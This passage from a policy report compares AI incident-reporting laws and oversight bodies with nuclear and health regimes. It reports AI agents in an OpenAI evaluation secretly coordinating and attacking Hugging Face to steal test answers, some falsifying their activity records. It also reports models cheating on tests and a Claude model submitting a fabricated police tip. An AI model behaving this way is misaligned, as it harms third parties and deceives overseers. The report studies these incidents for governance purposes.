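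| Law | Developers covered | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market, with exceptions | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those above 10²⁶ | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
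| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in New York |

California's law also requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois will add yearly outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

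*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer et al., 2026), explains the reasoning behind the California law. AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence and gives officials ways to check it. On this view, reports under the law matter mainly because lawmakers can learn from them.

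The Hugging Face attack tested that idea in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. About 1,200 of its AI agents found an unauthorized way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later.

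A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that California's emergency services office, which receives the reports, had concluded that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four types of incident require physical harm or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't judge this without the information a report would give them.

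The law also defines catastrophe on a much smaller scale than the 2023 statement. A California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The best-known loss-of-control incident so far still fell below that threshold. The emergency services office replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for ordinary hacking, but in this incident the company's own models carried out the attack.

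In Europe, OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, though its duty to do so was uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written before its rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects, which would exclude a hack. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind the courts.

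The Act also may not have applied, because an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. LawAI thinks the duty still applied because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

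The AI laws resemble the health regulations before 2005, when a new disease could spread without triggering any duty to report. LawAI wants California to require reports of events that a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not harm follows. The duty would also include near misses and apply to all of a frontier developer's models, even those below the computing threshold.

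More reports would be of limited use without powers to investigate them. According to LawAI, a company reporting an incident to California need only give its date, explain why it is reportable, state whether it arose from internal use and summarise it briefly. The law doesn't let the emergency services office demand a follow-up. The office also accepts reports from the public through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, much as the WHO follows up rumours, but the WHO can require a reply.

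Large developers must also send the office a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Those assessments have no minimum standard, so a company that looks less closely has less to disclose. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered officials to propose a wider definition of reportable incidents. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

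### Looking without a right to look

Outsiders examine AI models mostly at the developer's invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI, according to a Financial Times story reported in Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The next day the company signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR may do the job well, but a reactor operator cannot choose its examiner in this way.

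OpenAI also invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The figures on how many agents took part come from their report. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the two groups also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

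Public databases fill some of the gap. The AI Incident Database, run by volunteers and a non-profit, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development collect cases mostly from news reports. They show which harms attract attention, but they can't require companies to report incidents, and they miss incidents inside laboratories until someone discloses them.

| System | What it counts | Who must report | Who may look | What follows a breach |
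|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Kilograms of nuclear material | States | IAEA inspectors | Board finding, then the Security Council |
| Test-ban network | Vibrations, sound and radioactive traces | Nobody; stations send data automatically | All member states see the data | Governments respond; no inspections until the treaty is in force |
| Disease notification | Unusual outbreaks | States | WHO staff, if invited | Publicity and pressure |
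| AI, European Union | Training computation and serious incidents | Developers | The AI Office | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
| AI, California | Training computation and critical incidents | Developers | Nobody routinely; state lawyers can investigate | Fines |
| AI, voluntary testing | Performance on tests | Nobody | Testers, if invited | Nothing automatic |

### The false tip in Philadelphia

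A small incident in Philadelphia shows how slowly information can be passed on under these arrangements. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for help with unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and describing a sighting it had made up. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms.

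ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic knew or did | What the police knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Had not noticed the tip | Received an anonymous tip, which went to spam |
| 28 September | Discovered it | Nothing more |
| 7 October | Told the police | Learned that an AI model had written it |
| 9 October | Published a report without naming the organisations affected | |
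| 12 October | | Criticism of the delay appeared in the press |

The police had the tip for 81 days without knowing where it came from. No detective followed it up because it went to spam, and officials didn't explain why it ended up there. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or thrown suspicion on an innocent person.

Anthropic disclosed the case in a wider report on unintended behaviour, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. It deserves credit for publishing, because no law appears to have required it to report the tip to a regulator. Nobody had died or suffered serious harm, and the model hadn't hacked anything or deceived Anthropic to escape its control.

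If the disease rules' deadlines had still applied, counting from when Anthropic discovered the tip, the company would have had until 30 September to assess it and until 1 October to notify someone. It told the police six days after the second deadline. New York's 72-hour deadline would also have fallen on 1 October, but Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline early, since it would have fallen on 13 October.

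Those deadlines concern only the last nine days of the delay. The other 72 passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the incident, which makes the case more like Ebola in Guinea than Covid-19 in Wuhan. A shorter reporting deadline would have done little to help. LawAI's proposal to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents would address the longer part of the delay. Someone would also need to check the discovery date, which in this case comes from Anthropic alone.

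### What AI has no equivalent for

Nuclear safeguards rely on a physical material that is scarce and hard to make. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, contrasts this with AI models, which spread cheaply once developers release their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An inventory can reveal the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium but not the theft of a model, because copying leaves the original in place. Inspectors would have to look for evidence of the copying, such as unusual network traffic, and could not confirm later that every copy had been destroyed.

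Computing thresholds also go out of date faster than limits on plutonium. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics and on weapon designs that change slowly, while the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that it was falling about threefold a year for language models. At that rate, about two years after a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, another could match it with 10²⁵ and fall below California's threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold regularly, but each cut would cover more developers whose models pose little danger.

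UK AISI and its American counterpart both test what models can do, which seems the obvious alternative. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a model that fails to plan a cyberattack today may succeed tomorrow with better tools or clearer instructions. Models can also cheat. METR found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own activity.

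Testing an AI model can create a hazard, whereas weighing plutonium doesn't make it more dangerous. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to learn what it could do in the wrong hands, and the Hugging Face attack began in that kind of test. A budget for more testing therefore also needs to cover secure places to do it.

### Counting chips instead

Supporters of international AI agreements reply that inspectors should track the advanced chips used to train models, rather than the models themselves. Models are easy to copy, but the chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible to satellites. Under an agreement, inspectors could therefore count chips, record where they are and check what their owners do with them.

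Checking location is the simplest part. The Chip Security Act, a bill that American senators introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported advanced chips are. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The check depends on the chip's protection against tampering, because it assumes that the chip itself sent the reply.

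Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent ways to check whether states are following rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that cheated would have to defeat every method in use. But according to the report, many of the technologies still had to be built or properly tested, and governments could abuse such monitoring.

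The number of sites inspectors would have to watch depends on the threshold for monitoring. Baker and colleagues considered projects that use thousands of advanced chips, which only large organisations can afford. A draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, sets a much lower threshold because its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which fit in two servers and cost about half a million dollars new. That would catch many more secret projects, but universities and ordinary businesses would also be monitored.

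The IAEA's costs give a rough idea of what inspecting AI data centres would cost. The agency spends about €219 million a year, including overheads, on verification at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about €170,000 each. At that rate, inspecting 500 large data centres would cost about €85 million a year. AI inspections would probably cost more, because the inspection equipment is new and companies would demand strong protection for their secrets. Even at five times the price, the total would be about a tenth of 1 percent of what four American technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025. Trust is therefore a bigger obstacle than money, since governments would have to let foreigners monitor machines that also do military and commercial work.

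Chip controls would also weaken over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models what happens as a dangerous ability becomes cheaper to reproduce. More people and states find it worth acquiring, until policing them may cost more than governments are willing to pay. Export controls and similar measures therefore delay the spread of such abilities. Sytsma recommends using the delay to guard the other things someone needs to turn an AI ability into harm. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory materials, which would stay scarce after the models had become common.

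Tracking chips would not have prevented the incidents of 2026 or revealed them sooner. The Hugging Face attack and the Philadelphia tip both came from well-known developers, whose computers would have been on any register. Chip tracking is designed to find hidden projects and treaty violations, much as nuclear safeguards are designed to detect secret diversion of plutonium. Accidents at a declared site need incident reports and investigators, as they do at a nuclear plant. California can start on reporting and investigation by changing a legal definition, whereas much of the hardware for monitoring chips has yet to be built.

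## Comparing the international bodies

The inspectors who weigh plutonium and the officials who follow up rumours of outbreaks work for international bodies, which get their authority from treaties that governments chose to join. To judge whether international bodies do equivalent work on AI, an official needs to know who belongs to each body, how it makes decisions, who pays for it and how long it took to build.

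### The atomic agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN in December 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers to give the agency uranium to supply for electricity and medicine. The IAEA opened in 1957, but governments never handed over much uranium. For its first decade or so, the agency inspected only particular reactors and fuel, usually because the country selling them insisted.

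The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, extended inspection to all the nuclear material of member states without nuclear weapons. These states also promised never to acquire such weapons. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA's board approved the model agreement for these inspections in 1971, about 17 years after Eisenhower's speech. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, which states may decline.

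The IAEA has about 180 members, and the NPT has 191 parties if North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, still counts. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Members' dues to the agency follow the UN scale, which depends mainly on national income. Poorer countries pay a reduced share of the cost of safeguards.

The IAEA's 35-member board can act by majority, so it was able to find Iran in breach of its safeguards duties in June 2025 with only 19 votes in favour. The treaty's members meet every five years to review it, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects.

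The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, closing on 22 May. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concluded more narrowly that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes. No state's obligations lapsed, and inspectors still have the same rights. But the members have gone 16 years without agreeing on what to do next, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found them still divided in November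 over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, had no agency or dues. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory to check compliance with the limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

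### The test-ban organisation

India blocked the test-ban treaty in 1996 at the Geneva conference that had drafted it, where every member had to agree. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty is still not in force because it takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. The United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and North Korea have never done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

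In November 1996, the signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set up a commission to build its monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The treaty now has 187 signatories, which pay dues on an adjusted UN scale. The commission tries for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote. After 30 years it has built about nine-tenths of the network, but on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force. The ban looks less secure than the network, since President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis" with other countries.

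### The World Health Organization and the pandemic treaty

Diplomats proposed a world health body at the UN's founding conference in 1945. They signed the WHO's constitution the next year, and it took effect in April 1948. Each member has one vote in the World Health Assembly. The Assembly can adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, but they bind only the states that ratify them. It can also adopt regulations on some subjects, which bind every member that doesn't opt out in time. Few international bodies have a power like this, and it is why the rules on reporting outbreaks reach nearly every country.

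The WHO's dues follow the UN scale, but they have long covered only a minority of its spending. Voluntary gifts pay for most of the rest, so losing a large donor hurts the WHO more than it would hurt the IAEA. The United States, then one of 194 members, left on 22 January 2026. In CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the government blamed the WHO's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states. The WHO (2026) replied that the decision made both the United States and the world less safe. Lin (2026), writing for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that the organisation has lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. In May 2025, China promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no public record of any payment.

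That same month the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, though it won't bind any state until 60 have ratified it. Governments left the hardest question to an annex, and states can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex.

Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous new germ would quickly share samples and genetic data in return for some of the vaccines, drugs and tests that others make from them. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed* (2026) describes a dispute over the terms. Poorer countries remember how long they waited for Covid-19 vaccines, and many want users to sign a contract before they can see the data. Richer countries have accepted that 20 percent of the vaccines made in a pandemic would go to the WHO, but they say that conditions on data would slow research when speed matters most. James Love,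 who runs the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, suggests leaving the data open and attaching the conditions to the sale of products. Critics answer that poorer countries lose their leverage once the data is out.

In September negotiators were still arguing over which pathogens the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system covers, which laboratories and databases may take part, and whom its advisory group reports to, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). In November Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The new deadline is the World Health Assembly of May 2027. The United States is not in the talks and is making its own deals with individual countries.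 Some of these deals exchange pathogen data for health aid, and they could undercut the PABS annex. In October the United States voted with Israel and Argentina against a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics that 153 countries supported, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026).

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was easier to agree on than a nuclear treaty because President Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, and military planners doubted that such weapons were much use. The convention has nearly 190 members, which pay small dues in proportions based on the UN scale and decide by consensus. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto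 an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992. His admission prompted talks on declarations and inspections, which began in 1995. They collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American defence research and drug companies' secrets.

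A working group on the Biological Weapons Convention, set up in 2022, has resumed work on verification but has not yet produced an inspection system. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using AI to verify compliance.

| Body | Members | How it decides | Time to build | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, with the NPT | About 180; 191 in the treaty | Board by majority; treaty reviews by consensus | 17 years from proposal to general inspections | Inspecting, but shut out of key Iranian material; third failed review |
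| Test-ban organisation | 187 signatories | Consensus, then two-thirds | 30 years, about nine-tenths complete | Network works; treaty not in force |
| WHO | 194 before the US left | One vote each; two-thirds for treaties | 3 years to open; outbreak rules rewritten in 2005 | Has lost a quarter of its staff; pandemic treaty unfinished |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 | Consensus | 3 years to take effect; inspectorate never built | In force, without inspectors |

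### What AI has

Most international work on AI so far has been gathering evidence. Britain started the International AI Safety Report after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 30 governments nominate advisers, and editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN has its own version, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The UN also holds the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every country, but neither the panel nor the meeting can carry out inspections or set rules.

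The national testing institutes formed a network in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The members compare test methods, but the network has no treaty and can do only what its members agree to do.

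The only binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by council members. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, lets governments exempt their national security work, and would do little about a model that escaped its developer's control.

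The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 comes closest to the subject of the 2023 statement, because it names loss of control as a risk. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The list was still growing, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the French president's copy, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the matters that need quick results, but the word is missing from that passage in Canada's copy.

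Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to build ways to shut down their own models, even during training and internal use, and to accept outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Both would share alerts about serious incidents and publish test results in a common format. But companies agreed to follow the standards of national authorities, so an American company answers to the American government, which joined the discussions through its treasury secretary but didn't sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

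| AI arrangement | Began | Who takes part | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | About 30 governments, as advisers | Nothing |
| Network of institutes | 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at the start | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | States that ratify | National laws on rights and AI |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 2025 | All UN members | Nothing |
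| Paris Call | 2026 | Six to nine states, nine or ten companies | Nothing; voluntary promises |

At the international level, AI has research, the beginnings of shared testing, and two scientific panels, though one might be enough. No international body has the right to inspect, and the warning system has been promised but does not yet exist.

### Guterres's year

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks and to back it with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He also asked countries to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN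 chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

The next day the UN chief told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In September he had dismissed voluntary pauses that nobody could verify.

A year is very short compared with how long the older bodies took. The test-ban treaty took more than two and a half years to negotiate, and the Pandemic Agreement took more than three and still left out its main trade. The WHO's constitution took only a little over a year from proposal to signature, but its founders had just come out of a world war and were mostly merging existing bodies. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, so he won't be in office to push for an agreement. A framework by November 2027 is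 feasible if it means a text like the Paris Call with more signatures, but independent oversight by then is feasible only if governments give the job to people who already do the testing.

### What an AI agency could trade

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would inspect any project above a certain capability or amount of computing, and could restrict how widely developers deployed a system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the next month, but his advisory body on AI decided in 2024 not to recommend a new agency yet.

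Countries accepted IAEA inspections because doing so let them buy reactors and fuel from the states that wanted the inspections. States with advanced AI also have a few things they could offer in exchange for inspections.

Advanced chips are the closest match to reactor fuel, and the United States already controls their export. An agency could promise chips to countries that let inspectors into their data centres. This leverage would fade, though, because a chip keeps working for years after delivery, while a reactor needs new fuel every year or two. A chip's owner needs the seller again only to keep up with newer models.

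Access to frontier models is a weaker bargaining chip. Capable models are free to download, and governments would be wary of relying on another country's models after June 2026, when the US government cut off all foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's. Participants at the Barbados summit made a more promising proposal, for regional pools of processors that would give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. This would cost rich states little and give countries in the Global South a reason to join, much as peaceful nuclear technology once did.

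Nuclear history also shows the risk of such offers. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. An inspector might notice the misuse of a reactor, but an AI model that helps design medicines may also help with poisons without any change to the hardware it runs on.

The larger problem is that this trade would put inspectors in the wrong places. The NPT was a deal between states with the bomb and states without it, and the inspections fell on those without it. A similar arrangement for AI might be tolerable to someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, because the aim would be to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. But loss of control would most likely begin in the leading companies' own laboratories, in the United States or China. An agency that inspected a shared data centre in Barbados but not those laboratories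 would miss the danger the 2023 signatories had in mind.

For that danger, New START is the better precedent. Washington and Moscow admitted each other's inspectors in return for the right to inspect the other's missiles, not for technology. Under an American-Chinese agreement, each side would likewise accept limits on its largest training projects in return for being able to check the other's. An international agency could do the checking, since each side would be reluctant to let the other's officials into its data centres.

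### Who would refuse

The United States is the most obvious country to refuse international oversight of AI. It voted against the UN panel and stayed out of the Paris Call, and Trump's September pact with AI executives relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a president who believes that has little reason to let foreigners see how far ahead his country is. The United States also has better reasons to refuse, since inspectors could leak trade secrets and a cheating rival would gain from any limit it kept.

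China's position is harder to predict. Rendall and colleagues don't think it is yet determined to race to superintelligence. It has proposed its own AI cooperation organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai, so it doesn't object to international bodies as such. But a country that believes it is behind will suspect that any limit is meant to keep it there. China has long given a similar reason for staying out of nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, which have much larger arsenals. Most other countries would probably sign, because they have few large data centres to inspect.

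Countries might be able to start without the ones that refuse to join by using access to their markets as leverage. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify how well each country regulates AI, and that its members restrict trade with countries that fail. Aviation works partly this way, since American regulators can stop a foreign country's airlines from adding flights if its safety oversight is poor. The EU can already withdraw models from its market, but using that power against American companies would invite retaliation, and the power does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

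### The biological convention or the test ban

The biological convention looks like the likelier model at first. Like biology, AI is easy to copy, useful for almost everything, and held by private owners who guard their secrets. The objections the United States raised in 2001 to a verification protocol for the convention would apply to AI with little change. The Paris Call also shares the convention's main weakness, because nobody has the power to check its commitments.

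AI is harder to ban than germ weapons were, because governments didn't much value the germ weapons they gave up, and nobody is about to give up frontier AI. Governments haven't agreed on a narrower ban either, such as one on building systems that their developers can't shut down. But AI would be easier to inspect, because a dangerous germ can grow in any of thousands of small laboratories, while inspectors could count the chips behind the largest AI projects. Governments will probably sign a pledge without inspectors in the next year or two, but they would have less excuse for stopping there than they had with germ weapons in 2001.

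The founders of the test-ban organisation couldn't get the treaty into force, so they built the technical part anyway, with dues, staff and a shared stream of data. The network of AI institutes could do the same with common tests, a secure way to exchange alerts and a small permanent secretariat, none of which needs the approval of the states that would refuse inspections. The United States belonged to the network from the start, and it still pays into the test-ban system even though the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which it chairs in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China are both members.

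## Ranking the hazards with national risk registers

Parity by return depends on how dangerous each hazard is, and many governments already publish a ranking in a national risk register. Britain has published one since 2008 and explains its method in detail, so its register is a good test of whether these documents can be used to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### How Britain scores a hazard

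The British register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Each hazard has an owner, usually a government department, which does the scoring. The department starts by writing a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version of the event that is still plausible. An internal method guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, sets a minimum for entry. An accident or natural event generally needs at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack needs credible evidence that someone has the intent and the ability to carry it out. (The guide also writes the first figure as 0.00001 percent, which is a hundred times too small.)

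The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious acts, because those threats change quickly. Next it scores the harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven scales: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials combine the seven scores into one. Outside experts challenge the results, and officials plot each hazard on a grid of likelihood against impact.

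The bands below for likelihood and two of the impact measures come from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). Moving up one band multiplies the likelihood or the number of deaths by about five.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
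| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

### Where the three hazards sit

The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 and has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The positions below come from the grid in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026).

| Hazard | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5–25% | 5 (catastrophic) |
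| Nuclear war between two other states | 1–5% | 4 (significant) |
| Nuclear attack on Britain | Secret | Secret |
| AI | No score | No score |

Pandemics rank as high as anything in the register, and the only other risk in the same square of the grid is a failure of the water supply. Officials assume that up to half the population would fall ill from a new pathogen.

The public nuclear entry covers a limited war that begins when one state misreads another's intentions. It scores below a pandemic, probably because officials mainly count harm inside Britain. The 2025 scenario mentions economic disruption, refugees and tension between communities, but not the failed harvests that could make a nuclear war deadly far from the explosions. The 2025 edition gave the war a 5 to 25 percent chance. Officials have since moved it down a likelihood band, and it now shares a square of the risk matrix with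 heatwaves and floods. They also assess a nuclear attack on Britain, but the 2025 edition mentions this only in a footnote.

AI is not on the grid. Since 2022 the government has scored only *acute* risks, which are events that need an emergency response. It deals separately with *chronic* risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over years, and it classes AI as one of these, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

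The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes 26 chronic risks without scoring them. Officials argued that ordinary estimates of probability and impact work less well for lasting problems, so they used workshops and scenarios instead. The four pages on AI focus on frontier models. They cover biased decisions, job losses, fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, and a diagram links AI to biological weapons. They don't discuss AI systems escaping human control.

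In February 2026 a written question in Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that a separate AI risk register in the science department already included them. The July edition accordingly kept AI as a chronic risk. It came out two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's models. Like the acute risks on the register's grid, that attack had a date, a victim and an emergency response.

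### What the chronic label does to rank and money

Because AI has no rank, nobody can use the British grid to argue that it is more or less serious than a pandemic. AI can still affect the grid indirectly, since departments must show at each update how chronic risks make acute ones worse. If AI is making it easier to design a virus, for example, the likelihood of a biological attack should rise. In 2026, however, the likelihood band for the worst chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks fell from 0.2–1 percent to under 0.2 percent. Officials may have secret intelligence that justifies the change, but outsiders can't tell how much AI added to the estimate or what outweighed it.

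The effect on funding is harder to judge. The older method guide sorts the grid by colour. Hazards in red squares are likely to need their own plans, and the rest can mostly rely on generic ones. A hazard that is not on the grid gets no plan this way. When the July register appeared, Defence Online (2026) reported about £1 billion for a pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for biosecurity centres. UK AISI's planned budget is £60 million a year.

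But the high score may not explain the funding, and UK AISI received an extra £120 million in October without any score. Other chronic risks also get government attention. Antibiotic-resistant infections kill about 7,600 people a year in Britain, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, and they have a five-year national plan. Climate change has its own act of Parliament. A chronic risk seems to need its own law or plan to get sustained attention, and Britain still has no such law for frontier AI.

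### An open-ended scale in Switzerland

The Swiss method plots harm on a scale with no top band. Analysts at the Federal Office for Civil Protection estimate the harm from each event on twelve indicators, including deaths and lost confidence in the state, then convert the results into francs and add them up. They estimate how often natural and technical hazards would happen, but for deliberate attacks they judge only how plausible one is and use a separate chart. In their 2020 edition, a long power shortage and an influenza pandemic were among the largest risks.

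The Dutch method falls between the two. It has a top band for deaths, but the band starts at 10,000, ten times the British figure.

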